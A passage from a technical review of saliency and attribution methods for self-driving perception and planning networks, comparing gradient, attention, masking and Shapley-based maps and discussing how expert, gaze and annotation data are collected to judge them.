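The left car now scores 4 and the right car 0. Liu and colleagues compute such a map for every detected object, rescale each map and add them up. To explain a single detection, an engineer would keep only that object's map. A second version, FullGrad-CAM++, uses only the positive gradients.

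On the road images, both versions matched people's gaze maps better than Grad-CAM did, for both detectors and both sets of images. Liu and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests on 5,000 everyday photographs from MS-COCO. These tests remove or restore parts of the image in the map's order of importance and record how the detector's confidence changes. Grad-CAM, the older method, scored 0.741 for deletion and 0.109 for insertion, against 0.521 and 0.004 for FullGrad-CAM (higher is better for both). It also scored higher when they picked one object at random from each image, with 0.647 against 0.407 for deletion. Keeping the position fixes a flaw in the formula, but it did not make the maps more faithful by this measure.

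### Attention weights combined with gradients

An image transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector. In each layer, the attention weights *A* control how the patches exchange information. An extra element collects a summary of the whole image, from which the model computes its output. The simplest map shows the summary element's attention weights in the last layer, but for a given image this map is the same whether the output being explained is "slow down" or "turn left".

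Gradients make the map specific to an action, because ∂*y*/∂*A* measures how much that action's score would change with each attention weight. An earlier method, which Zhu and colleagues call GenericAtt, multiplies each weight by its gradient, keeps the positive products and averages them over the layer's heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights. It then adds the identity matrix, because each patch's content also carries over unchanged to the next layer. Multiplying the resulting matrices across all layers estimates how much each patch contributes to the summary.

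Zhu and colleagues changed two things in their method, Smooth Noise Norm Attention (SNNA). An attention weight states what fraction of a patch's vector to take, so a large fraction of a tiny vector still adds very little. SNNA therefore multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it applies to:

*Ā* = mean over heads of (*A* ‖*v*‖ ⊙ ∂*y*/∂*A*)⁺ + *I*,

where ‖*v*‖ is that length, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, ⁺ keeps the positive ones and *I* is the identity matrix. The second change borrows from SmoothGrad. SNNA multiplies the combined matrix by the last layer's attention gradient, averaged over five copies of the image with random noise added. The summary element's row of the result, enlarged to the size of the image, is the map.

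Researchers compared SNNA with raw attention and GenericAtt on a 12-layer transformer that predicted which of four actions were possible in BDD-OIA scenes. In each of 1,000 test images, they hid up to 20% of the image, starting with the highest-scoring parts, filled the gaps with the image's average colour, and added up the model's accuracy at each step. A lower total means the map found parts that mattered more to the model. Raw attention scored 672.95, GenericAtt 654.52 and SNNA 644.45. SNNA also had the lowest total when they blanked the patches or the attention weights inside the network instead.

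The gain over GenericAtt is modest, at about 1.5%. The totals also measure agreement with human labels of the possible actions, which was 74.6% before any masking, rather than the change in the model's own output. "Noise-free" is partly a judgement about how the maps look. Zhu and colleagues criticise raw attention for marking flower beds and a distant traffic sign, but they acknowledge that nobody has labelled which pixels are noise. If a model did use the flower beds, a map that left them out would be less accurate.

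### PilotNet and VisualBackProp

Two driving systems from 2017 each paired a map with a test of whether the marked regions affected the steering. The first was PilotNet, whose engineers at NVIDIA wanted a map that could run in the test car while it drove. Their method, VisualBackProp, uses activations only:

1. Average the channels in each of PilotNet's five convolutional layers, which gives one map per layer.
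2. Enlarge the deepest map to the size of the map one layer closer to the image, and multiply the two.
3. Repeat with the result until it reaches the size of the image.

A pixel is bright only if the units above it were active in every layer. Deep layers contain less irrelevant detail and shallow layers have better resolution, so multiplying their activations gives the map some of both advantages. The method took 2.0 milliseconds per image, about a twelfth of the time for layer-wise relevance propagation, and the two methods' maps looked very similar.

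Bojarski and colleagues also used it to debug steering networks trained on 190,000 road images. When the left lane marking disappeared between two frames, the bright region moved to the right marking. In one sharp turn, where the steering was off by more than 20 degrees, the map highlighted a poor cue.

*Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) objects that VisualBackProp doesn't use the network's output. It ignores the three layers between PilotNet's convolutional layers and the steering command. Replacing the weights in those layers with random numbers would leave the map unchanged, even though the car would no longer steer correctly. VisualBackProp therefore shows what the convolutional layers respond to, and linking that to steering requires separate evidence.

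In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) tested their saliency map with the shifting experiment described earlier. They selected all pixels above a threshold on the map and widened the selection by 30 pixels, a margin they found by trial. They then moved the selection, the rest of the image or the whole image sideways by various distances, and recorded the median change in steering over 200 images. When they shifted the selection, the steering changed linearly with distance, and nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image.

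This is good evidence that the steering depended on something in the selected area, but weaker evidence for the map's details. The 30-pixel margin includes plenty of road around each marking, and the experiment had no comparison area of the same size, such as a random strip of road. The result was also easy to interpret because PilotNet had a single output. By the time of *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), the network produced a path instead.

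### Kim and Canny's filtered attention

Kim and Canny (2017) made the map part of the network in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. Their steering model reduced each image to a grid of 10 × 20 cells and learned an attention weight for each cell, with the weights adding up to 1. The model multiplied each cell's features by its weight before computing the steering, so a cell with a weight near zero could have little influence.

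A cell with a large attention weight might still have no effect on the steering prediction. Kim and Canny explain that attention has to pick out everything that *might* matter, such as bushes in places where road signs often stand, and that the later layers determine what is used. To find the regions that affected the prediction, they scattered 500 points over the image, more densely where attention was high, clustered the points into blobs, and outlined each one. They then blacked out one blob at a time, ran the model again, and kept only the blobs whose removal made the prediction worse.

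On recordings from the company Comma.ai, 62% of the blobs were spurious, as were 58% on highway recordings from a Hyundai research centre. The full data covered about 16 hours of driving and more than 1.2 million frames. Adding attention reduced the model's accuracy little, if at all. On the Comma.ai test data, the average steering error was 2.54 degrees for a PilotNet-style network without attention and between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with it. On a third dataset, from Udacity, the error was 4.12 degrees without attention and between 4.15 and 4.19 degrees with it.

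So anyone who showed drivers the unfiltered map would have been asking them mostly about regions irrelevant to the steering. However, the filter may discard relevant regions when several cues would each be enough, as at the junction described earlier. If either lane marking can keep the car in its lane, the filter may discard both. Blacking out parts of the road also produces unusual images, and a model may react to the black shape itself.

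*Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reported the same problem with unfiltered attention in another model. It added the same kind of attention to ChauffeurNet, a driving network from Waymo, and found the maps too "vague and verbose" to help explain the network.

### Recent practice

Researchers have since applied integrated gradients to production-scale models, but not always with the causal checks. In November 2026, *TuringPAI* used the method to compare two versions of XPeng's driving model. One version passes on all the visual information from the seven cameras, and the other compresses it to run on the car's computer. XPeng's team compared the two sets of maps by eye to see whether the model had lost any important cues through compression.

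Both versions marked broadly the same objects. In a daytime left turn, both marked the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. The compressed version's maps tended to be more concentrated, with weaker responses on sky, buildings and vegetation. In the night scene, the compressed version's maps also marked a road user at the front left who barely showed in the other version's maps. The team says this "may indicate an additional visual cue".

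A difference between the two versions' integrated-gradients maps may mean that the model relies on different parts of the scene, but it can also arise because the gradients along the fade from the baseline to the input image changed. The team reports no agreement score and no masking test for these maps. Hiding the highlighted road user and measuring how far each version's path moved would be a more direct test. The maps also cover only the last of the four input frames, so they can't show whether the model relies on earlier movement. The driving results are better evidence that compression did little harm, since the two versions' average and final position errors differed by at most 1.2%.

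*Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (November 2025) used integrated gradients to measure how much of a steering model's saliency fell to the left of the lane. The researchers trained PilotNet and a deeper network, ResNet, on US recordings, either as filmed or mirrored to imitate driving on the left. They then trained some of the models further on 30,000 frames from Australian highways. They averaged each model's maps over a random selection of test images before calculating the share of saliency to the left.

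| Training | PilotNet: steering error | PilotNet: saliency on the left | ResNet: steering error | ResNet: saliency on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US images | 343.6 | 25.3% | 359.6 | 16.1% |
| Mirrored US images | 930.0 | 75.0% | 824.3 | 64.9% |
| US images, then Australian | 4.2 | 41.2% | 4.2 | 44.0% |
| Mirrored US images, then Australian | 3.5 | 53.4% | 3.9 | 52.2% |

The steering errors are mean squared errors on Australian roads. The researchers interpret 53.4% as a healthy focus on the left and 75.0% as overcompensation, but only the steering errors justify that interpretation.

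The averages also don't show which features the models used. The researchers suggest that the model trained only on mirrored images may have relied on features such as reversed road signs. This is plausible, since mirroring a road also mirrors its signs, but the share of saliency for the whole left side doesn't show whether the model used a sign or a lane marking. To test the suggestion, they would have to hide the signs in individual frames and see whether the steering changed.

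## Computing maps by removing parts of the scene

An engineer can also find out what a driving model relies on by hiding part of the image, running the model again and recording how much the output changes. Masking methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work even on a supplier's model whose gradients the engineer can't see. But they need far more computation, because one map can take thousands of runs. The engineer also has to decide what to replace the hidden part with and which parts to hide together. Much of the disagreement between masking methods comes from those two decisions.

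### Hiding one region at a time

The simplest method is occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a photo classifier located the object in a picture or just used its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and monitored the output. For a driving model, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the original frame and record the output *y*.
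2. Cover one patch *p* and run the model again.
3. Subtract the new output from *y* to get the patch's score.
4. Move the patch by a fixed step and repeat until it has covered the whole image.

The score is

*a*ₚ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *p*).

The number of runs depends on the step size. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) moved a square 64 pixels wide across images of 224 × 224 pixels, 8 pixels at a time. That makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs. Six full-size camera images would need many more.

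The size of the patch also affects the map. A small square can't cover a nearby truck, so the model may still detect the truck from the part left visible. A large square may cover both a traffic light and the car below it, so the score doesn't show the effect of each one separately.

### What to put in the gap

A camera image has no pixel value that means "missing", so the hidden region has to be filled with something, commonly grey, black, a blur or the average colour of the surroundings. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later version of occlusion that uses random pixel values.

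Filling a removed region with a plain colour can add evidence that was not in the scene. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval region on a plain background as a balloon. In driving, a grey rectangle over an empty lane might resemble the back of a lorry. The planner would then brake, and the map would give a high score to a patch of bare road.

Blurring avoids the sharp edges but may hide too little. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings and the remaining coarse detail. For example, a blurred red lamp still appears as a red glow. A third option is to fill the region with realistic content from a generative model, but at a junction the model might well add another traffic light.

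The fill value also determines the baseline for the score. Covering a red light with grey gives a baseline with no visible signal, whereas the edit by Gagvani and colleagues gave one with a green light. A planner could react differently to the two changes, and neither result would be wrong. An engineer can repeat the masking with a second fill value to see which scores depend on the choice.

### Random masks: RISE and D-RISE

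Occlusion hides one patch while everything else stays visible. RISE hides about half the image at a time, in thousands of random patterns, and scores each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel is visible:

*a*ᵢ = E[*f*(*x* ⊙ *M*) | *M*ᵢ = 1] ≈ (1/(*Np*)) Σₙ *f*(*x* ⊙ *M*ₙ) *M*ₙᵢ.

Here *M* is a random mask with 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones, ⊙ multiplies matching pixels, *N* is the number of masks and *p* is the probability that a pixel stays visible. Petsiuk and colleagues computed it like this:

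1. Draw a grid of 7 × 7 cells and keep or hide each cell with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which darkens the hidden regions to black, and run the model.
4. After all the runs, add up the masks, weighting each by the output it produced, and divide by *Np*.

They used coarse cells because hiding individual pixels at random can change a network's output erratically, and because there are too many combinations of pixels to sample well. One of their classifiers needed 4,000 masks per image and the other needed 8,000. Some maps were still noisy, especially when the objects in an image differed in size.

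RISE scores are easy to misread. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the smoothing of the masks, a pixel's score is the mean prediction when that pixel is included. A region with no effect therefore scores about the average over all masks, not zero. If the "brake" score averages 0.60, an irrelevant patch of sky also scores about 0.60, and a traffic light with 0.80 is only 0.20 higher. Software that stretches the colour scale from the lowest score to the highest can make a difference of 0.01 look as large as one of 0.20.

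A detector produces many boxes for each masked image, so it has no single output to average. D-RISE, the detector version, instead weights each mask by the similarity score introduced earlier, which Petsiuk and colleagues calculate as a product:

*s*(*t*, *j*) = overlap × class similarity × objectness,

where *t* is the detection to explain, *j* is a box that the detector proposes for the masked image, and objectness is the confidence term. The best-matching box sets the mask's weight.

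Suppose the target is a truck. With one mask, the best box has an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.9. The mask's weight is the product of these three terms, about 0.65, so a low value in any of them makes the weight low. Another mask hides the cargo area, and the detector reports a bus in the same place. If the class similarity falls to 0.2 and the other two terms stay the same, the weight falls to about 0.14.

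With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics card. The same runs can be reused for every detection in the image, since only the similarities have to be recomputed. In 2024, *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* adapted another classifier method, MFPP, to detectors.

D-RISE showed that detectors tested on everyday photographs often use context outside the object's box, such as the tap when they locate a sink. A bright region outside a truck's box may therefore correctly show what the detector used, even if an expert who marked only the truck would count it as a mistake.

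D-RISE can also explain a missed detection, because the target box doesn't have to come from the detector. An engineer can draw a box around a pedestrian the detector missed and find out which regions, when left visible, bring the detector closest to reporting her. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that gradient methods can't do this because they have no output to start from.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

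Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. In attribution, the players are the parts of the input and the payoff is the model's output. Let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the parts in the set *S* are visible and the fill value replaces the rest. With *n* parts, the score of part *i* is

*a*ᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

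where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of parts in it. The second bracket is the change in the output when part *i* joins the parts already visible. The first bracket is the probability that exactly those parts come before *i* in a random order. In other words, the engineer starts with everything hidden, reveals the parts one by one in random order, notes how much the output changes when part *i* appears, and averages over all orders.

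The scores add up to the difference between the output for the full scene and the output for the fully hidden one. Interchangeable parts get equal scores, a part that never changes the output gets zero, and each part's score for the sum of two outputs is the sum of its scores for the two. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved a similar result for all methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, and called the resulting scores SHAP values. These proofs take *v* as given, however, so two engineers who use different fill values can both compute exact Shapley values and get different maps.

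Calculating Shapley values exactly for n objects takes 2ⁿ runs of the model. Ten objects require 1,024 runs and 20 require more than a million, or about 29 hours for a single frame at ten runs per second. Shapley values are therefore most practical when the input is a short list of objects, as in path prediction.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates the values from fewer runs:

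1. Draw random combinations of visible parts and run the model on each.
2. Give each combination with *k* visible parts the weight (*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *k*) · *k* · (*n* − *k*)], where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* parts out of *n*.
3. Fit a linear formula, *a*₀ + Σ *a*ᵢ*z*ᵢ, to the outputs, where *z*ᵢ is 1 if part *i* is visible and 0 if not. Force it to match the output exactly for the fully hidden scene and for the complete one.
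4. Use the fitted coefficients *a*ᵢ as the scores.

With four parts, combinations that show or hide only one part count most, with a weight of 0.25 each, while those that show two get 0.125. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fit gives the exact Shapley values if it includes every combination. An older method, LIME, fits the same kind of linear formula, but its designers chose the weights by judgement, and its scores may not add up to the model's output.

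These combinations include scenes that never occur. Hiding a car but not its shadow, for instance, produces an image unlike anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey describe an unresolved dispute about whether to use such scenes. One side accepts them, because separating two parts that always occur together is the way to find out which one the model uses. The other side considers the model's behaviour on them irrelevant, and wants to replace hidden parts with whatever would be likely given the visible ones. If the fill value doesn't produce effects of its own, the first position seems the better fit for the engineer, who wants to know what the network uses.

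### Two cues that would each be enough

The junction scene with the red light and the braking car shows how these methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In this constructed model, the strength of braking is

*y* = min(1, *light* + *car*),

where each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Both are present, so the sum is 2 and *y* is 1.

The plain gradient is zero for both cues, because a slight change in either leaves the sum above 1. Occlusion also gives zero for both, because the model still brakes fully when only the light or only the car is removed.

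Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero increases both cues together from 0 to 1. When each cue is at *t*, braking is min(1, 2*t*), which rises until *t* = 0.5 and then stays flat. The gradient for each cue is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so each cue scores 0.5.

Shapley values average each cue's contribution over the two orders in which the cues can be added. If the light is added first, it raises braking from 0 to 1 and the car adds nothing, and the reverse holds if the car is added first, so each cue scores 0.5. KernelSHAP gives the same result here because its two scores must add up to 1 and the two cues are interchangeable.

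| Method | Light | Car | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | Would braking change if this cue became slightly weaker? |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | Would braking change if only this cue disappeared? |
| RISE | 1 | 1 | How strong is braking on average when this cue is visible? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much braking does this cue add while both fade in together? |
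| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much braking does this cue add on average over all orders? |

(The RISE scores assume that each cue is visible half the time. A region with no effect would score 0.75.)

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used the same kind of function to show how gradients and single removals can miss important inputs. But whether a zero is a mistake depends on the question. An accident investigator who asks whether the car would have braked without the red light needs the occlusion result, where a zero means that it would have. A score of 0.5 would mislead an investigator who took it to mean that removing the light halves the braking.

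The 0.5 also doesn't tell the engineer whether the light alone is enough to cause braking. Suppose a second model brakes only if both cues are present, so that *y* = *light* × *car*. Integrated gradients and Shapley values again give each cue 0.5, as Sarpong and Commey show for this function, but only the second model would run a red light on an empty road. Occlusion distinguishes the two models, because removing either cue reduces braking from 1 to 0 only in the second. The most direct test is to hide the car and everything else that might cause braking, and see whether the model still brakes.

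The fill value can change these results too. If the engineer uses a blur that leaves the red glow visible, the "hidden" light still counts as 1. The first model then brakes fully in every combination, so the light and the car both get a Shapley value of zero.

### Searching six cameras for what a planner needs

Yang and colleagues combine two of these tests in their method for planners, which scores superpixels from all six cameras on sufficiency and necessity. Let *P* be the path for the full input, *P*(*S*) the path when only the regions in *S* are visible, and *P*(*V* \ *S*) the path when only those regions are hidden. The scores for sufficiency and necessity are

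*F*suf(*S*) = −‖*P*(*S*) − *P*‖₂ and *F*nec(*S*) = ‖*P*(*V* \ *S*) − *P*‖₂,

and the method maximises a weighted sum of the two,

*F*(*S*) = *λ*suf *F*suf(*S*) + *λ*nec *F*nec(*S*).

A sufficiency score near zero means the selected regions alone are enough to almost reproduce the path. A large necessity score means the path shifts a lot when they are removed. Yang and colleagues use both scores because either alone can mislead. Regions that are sufficient but not necessary may be redundant background, and hiding a region can disturb the planner even if the region explains little about the path.

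The greedy search starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that increases *F* the most. That increase becomes the region's attribution. In the constructed two-cue case, with braking as the output, the search first adds one cue because it is enough to reproduce the braking, which increases *F* by *λ*suf. Adding the second cue increases *F* by *λ*nec, because hiding both cues stops the braking. The two interchangeable cues therefore get equal scores only if the weights are equal. Otherwise one outranks the other, and which one depends on how the search breaks the tie.

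Planners are slow to run, so Yang and colleagues search in two stages. They merge neighbouring superpixels into groups and rank the groups, then rank the superpixels inside each group while keeping all higher-ranked groups selected. With 300 superpixels, a full greedy search would evaluate 300 candidates for the first place, 299 for the second and so on, or 45,150 in all. With 30 groups of 10, the first stage would need 465 evaluations and the second 1,650.

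The drawback of this shortcut is that the order of the groups is fixed after the first stage. If a small traffic light shares a group with unimportant parts of a building, the search reaches it late, and its score reflects only what it adds to everything already selected. The paper also describes the fill only as "a baseline value", so it is hard to judge how much of the planner's reaction comes from the fill itself. Even with the shortcut, a map takes minutes to compute, which is too long for use while driving.

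### Predicting errors from the maps

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the maps contain information about when a planner goes wrong. The idea goes back at least to Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*. In the comparison mentioned earlier, they trained one network on saliency maps and another on camera images to predict PilotNet's steering errors above five degrees. For steering angles up to 30 degrees, the network trained on maps predicted 42% of these errors and the one trained on images predicted 18%. Between 60 and 90 degrees, both predicted 68%. These percentages don't account for false alarms.

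Yang and colleagues reduced each map to three numbers: how evenly the attribution is spread over all the pixels (its entropy), how widely it is spread within each camera's view, and how unequally it is divided among the six cameras. They expected a planner that depends on a small region or a single camera to be more fragile.

The test used the 150 scenes in the validation set of nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. Yang and colleagues fitted simple statistical models to predict two kinds of error. The first was a collision, where the planned path would take the car through the box around an obstacle. The second was the average distance between the planned path and the recorded car's actual path. For collisions they report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen colliding path gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, with 0.5 being chance.

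| Predictors | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions (AUROC): object layout | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Collisions (AUROC): attribution statistics | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Path error (rank correlation): object layout | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Path error (rank correlation): attribution statistics | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Object layout means the number of visible objects, their spread within each view and their division among the cameras. The comparison matters because a crowded scene might both spread out the map and make a collision more likely. The attribution statistics did clearly better than layout, and they still worked on scenes left out of the fitting, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.78. Flagging the tenth of those scenes with the highest predicted path error caught 40 to 42% of the worst tenth, compared with 10% for random flagging.

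A wider set of ten controls includes the car's own speed, the number of nearby objects and the number of approaching vehicles. These controls predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.70 for BridgeAD and 0.69 for UniAD, which reduces the maps' advantage to between 0.07 and 0.08. For UniAD's path error, the controls did better than the maps, with a rank correlation of 0.41 against 0.30. Nearly all of that came from speed, which alone reached 0.40. Combining the maps with the controls raised the correlation to 0.48.

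The result also depends on the attribution method. When Yang and colleagues computed the same three statistics from RISE maps, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.73. Entropy was the best single predictor of collisions for BridgeAD and UniAD, but the spread within each view was best for GenAD, so an engineer can't carry over a rule such as "concentrated maps are dangerous" from one planner to another.

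The test was open-loop, so the planners produced paths for recorded frames but never drove. A planned path that crosses another car's recorded position counts as a collision even if, on a real road, either driver would have reacted in time. The evidence that the maps help find risky plans is fairly good, but no experts judged the maps, so it doesn't show whether a driver would agree with them.

### Adding and removing objects

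If a planner takes a list of objects as input, an engineer can delete a car from the list instead of painting over it in an image, so she doesn't need to choose a fill value. She then runs the planner again and measures how far the path moves. Researchers have used such removals to decide which objects are relevant to a driving decision.

Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, argue that removing objects fails in the same way as occlusion did in the two-cue case. In their example, a car waits to turn left at a T-junction while two vehicles approach. If either vehicle is removed, the car still has to wait for the other, so both count as irrelevant.

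Another method starts with an empty road and adds an object instead of removing one. It computes the planner's path before and after adding the object, and defines the object's relevance as the average distance between the two paths over the next five seconds. In a simulated junction, with the open-source driving software Autoware as the planner, a car that approached from the left and turned across the vehicle's route scored 6.1 metres, while a car that stopped to give way scored 0.

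Adding objects to an empty road can also miss objects that matter. Suppose a parked van blocks the lane and an oncoming car prevents the planner from going round it. On an otherwise empty road, the oncoming car would stay in its lane and the planned path wouldn't change, so the car would score 0 even though it is the reason for stopping. Shapley values average an object's effect over every order in which the objects could be added. Adding the object to an empty road measures only its effect when added first, and removing it from the full scene measures only its effect when added last.

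Lusvarghi and colleagues note that human annotators had labelled a car like the one giving way as relevant, and consider their own measure more accurate. The comparison isn't quite fair to the annotators, who labelled anything that could influence the driving. The simulator also gave the planner each car's future path, which showed that the other car would stop, whereas a human driver has to allow for the possibility that it won't.

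Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, add objects that don't exist. Their aim is to save computation by examining only part of the camera image at high resolution. They place a hypothetical object at one point after another on a grid around the car and check whether the planner's action would change. The result is a map of sensitive places,

*Z*(*S*) = {*q* : *π*(*S* ∪ {*o*_q}) ≠ *π*(*S*)},

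where *S* is the current list of objects, *π* is the planner and *o*_q is a hypothetical object with position and motion *q*. For a simple braking controller, the map is a corridor in front of the car. The corridor gets shorter once the car is slowing down, and it disappears during hard braking because no stronger action is left.

This map can mark an empty piece of road as important, which is useful for actions such as "may accelerate". Drivers also look at empty space, for example when they check a clear blind spot before changing lanes, but an ordinary saliency map may have nothing to highlight there.

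Pham and colleagues also look for the detected objects that support the current action. For the braking controller, these are the objects that would each justify the action alone. They don't require that removing an object change the action, because the list would then be empty when two objects each justify hard braking. On three driving datasets, checking only the sensitive places and the supporting objects used about a quarter of the pixels and gave the same action as processing the whole frame at high resolution in 97.5 to 98.7% of frames.

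The grid can miss sensitive places between its points. The hypothetical object also has a fixed size and approaches at a fixed speed, so the map might look different for a slow pedestrian and a fast motorcycle. An end-to-end planner that works directly from camera images has no object list to edit, so the engineer would have to insert the pedestrian into the images, and the planner might react to flaws in the edit.

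## Collecting expert judgements

Measuring how well a saliency map agrees with expert judgement requires a reference, which depends on which experts the researchers choose and how they collect the judgements. At a junction, the same driver may outline one object as important, look at another, and approve of a heatmap that highlights a third.

### Who counts as an expert

"Expert" could mean a safety engineer, a driving instructor, an experienced driver or anyone with a licence. A safety engineer knows how driving systems fail, and might mark low sun shining into the camera. An instructor is used to explaining what a learner overlooked. An experienced driver handles junctions well, but partly by habit, so she may not be able to say which cues she used.

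Many studies described as comparisons with human judgement used ordinary drivers or volunteers. For the gaze dataset BDD-A, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*, recruited 45 people with more than a year of driving experience and asked them to imagine that they were driving instructors. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, gave much the same instruction to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, after selecting people who knew US driving rules. The workers' written explanations form the dataset BDD-X. Imagining the role may make people watch more carefully, but it doesn't give them an instructor's experience. When a later paper mentions "the driving instructor's perspective", readers can easily think that real instructors took part.

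The two annotators in *X-Blocks* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) are closer to experts in the usual sense. One specialised in AI and automated vehicles, the other in human factors and transport. But they judged written explanations from BDD-X, not saliency maps.

Ordinary drivers are a reasonable source of judgements about what a competent driver would expect, but a weak one for a safety case, where the assessor wants to know about hazards that most drivers have never met. In either case, a paper should report who provided the judgements.

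Skill at explaining may also change what people look at. In a 2022 eye-tracking experiment reported in *HSI*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues asked 62 people to explain why a photograph deserved its label, such as "snail" or "harp". Two data scientists rated the explanations. People whose gaze ranged more widely tended to explain better (a correlation of 0.48), so the researchers built their reference from that group only. The photographs showed everyday objects, so the result is at most weak evidence about driving.

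### The forms of judgement

| Form | Instruction | Data | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking in advance | Mark what matters for this action | Regions or ranked objects | People mark what they can name and leave out context |
| Choosing reasons | Tick the reasons that apply | Labels for the whole scene | The list limits the possible answers |
| Gaze in the car | Drive | One driver's gaze points | Eyes rest straight ahead and wander to irrelevant things |
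| Gaze in the laboratory | Watch the video as if supervising a driver | Several viewers' gaze on the same frames | Viewers can't look beyond the screen |
| Rating a map | Say how good this map is | Points on a scale | The map suggests its own justification |
| Predicting the model | Say what the model will do | Share of correct predictions | People may judge from the scene and ignore the map |

When experts mark a scene in advance, they see the scene and the driving action but not the saliency map, and they outline or rank whatever matters. What they mark depends on how the question is worded. If they are asked for anything that *could* affect the driving, they will mark a car that is giving way, as the annotators did in the data that Lusvarghi and colleagues examined, but they may leave that car out if they are asked what caused the braking.

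People also mark less of an image than they use to recognise it. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß et al.) describes a 2019 experiment in which participants ranked 50 segments of a photograph by their relevance to what it showed. They ranked the main object first and neglected its surroundings. A second group, shown the segments one after another, needed fewer of them to name the scene when the order came from a network's attributions than when it came from the first group's rankings. Evidently the first group had undervalued context that helps people recognise a scene. Similarly, a driver who outlines a cyclist may leave out the narrowing lane that makes the cyclist a problem.

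### Reasons from a list

BDD-OIA is the best-known driving dataset in which annotators chose reasons for actions from a list, and several of the attribution studies described above used it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) built it for *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* from 22,924 five-second clips in a large collection of dashboard videos. Mechanical Turk workers labelled each clip with the possible actions (move forward, stop or slow down, go left, go right) and with reasons from a list of 21, such as "traffic light is green" or "obstacle: person". Going left or right includes changing lanes, because the videos contained too few real turns.

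BDD-OIA labels record what a driver *could* do, which often differs from what the driver did. A driver who went straight may also have been free to turn. When the researchers instead derived labels from the cars' motion sensors, the training images included 6,773 cases of moving forward and only 94 of going right. So if a model plans to go straight, a BDD-OIA label can confirm that this was possible and give a reason for it, but it doesn't show why going straight was better than turning.

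A fixed list makes answers easy to count and compare. But a worker can't report a reason that isn't on the list, and seeing "road is clear" there may prompt her to tick it. Some reasons are also used far more than others, from 7,805 times for "traffic light is green" down to 150 for "no lane on the left". The biggest drawback for checking a heatmap is that the reasons have no location. If a scene has a dozen cars, the researcher has to use their own judgement to pick the one that "obstacle: car" refers to before comparing it with the map.

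For BDD-X, workers wrote free-text explanations instead of choosing from a list. They watched videos of about 40 seconds, which they could pause and rewind, and entered what the driver did and why in separate boxes. The dataset covers more than 26,000 actions in 77 hours of driving. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are often rationalisations, because an observer wrote them rather than the driver, and that nobody can obtain a human account of how a neural controller made its decisions.

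### Gaze in the car

Eye tracking seems to avoid these problems because it records where people look instead of what they say. *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (Palazzi, Abati et al., 2017) describes the DR(eye)VE dataset, for which eight drivers wore eye-tracking glasses while a camera on the car's roof filmed the road. The dataset contains 74 five-minute drives, or 555,000 frames. Each frame's gaze map combines the gaze points from about one second around it.

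Most of these gaze maps look alike because the drivers' eyes kept returning to the vanishing point, where the road meets the horizon. The gaze map differed clearly from the average map for that drive in only about 20% of frames. Annotators sorted those frames by hand. Some showed the driver preparing a manoeuvre, while others contained recording errors or "inattentive" moments, such as a look at an advertisement. A further group was "subjective", such as frames in which a driver read a road sign that someone who knew the road would have ignored.

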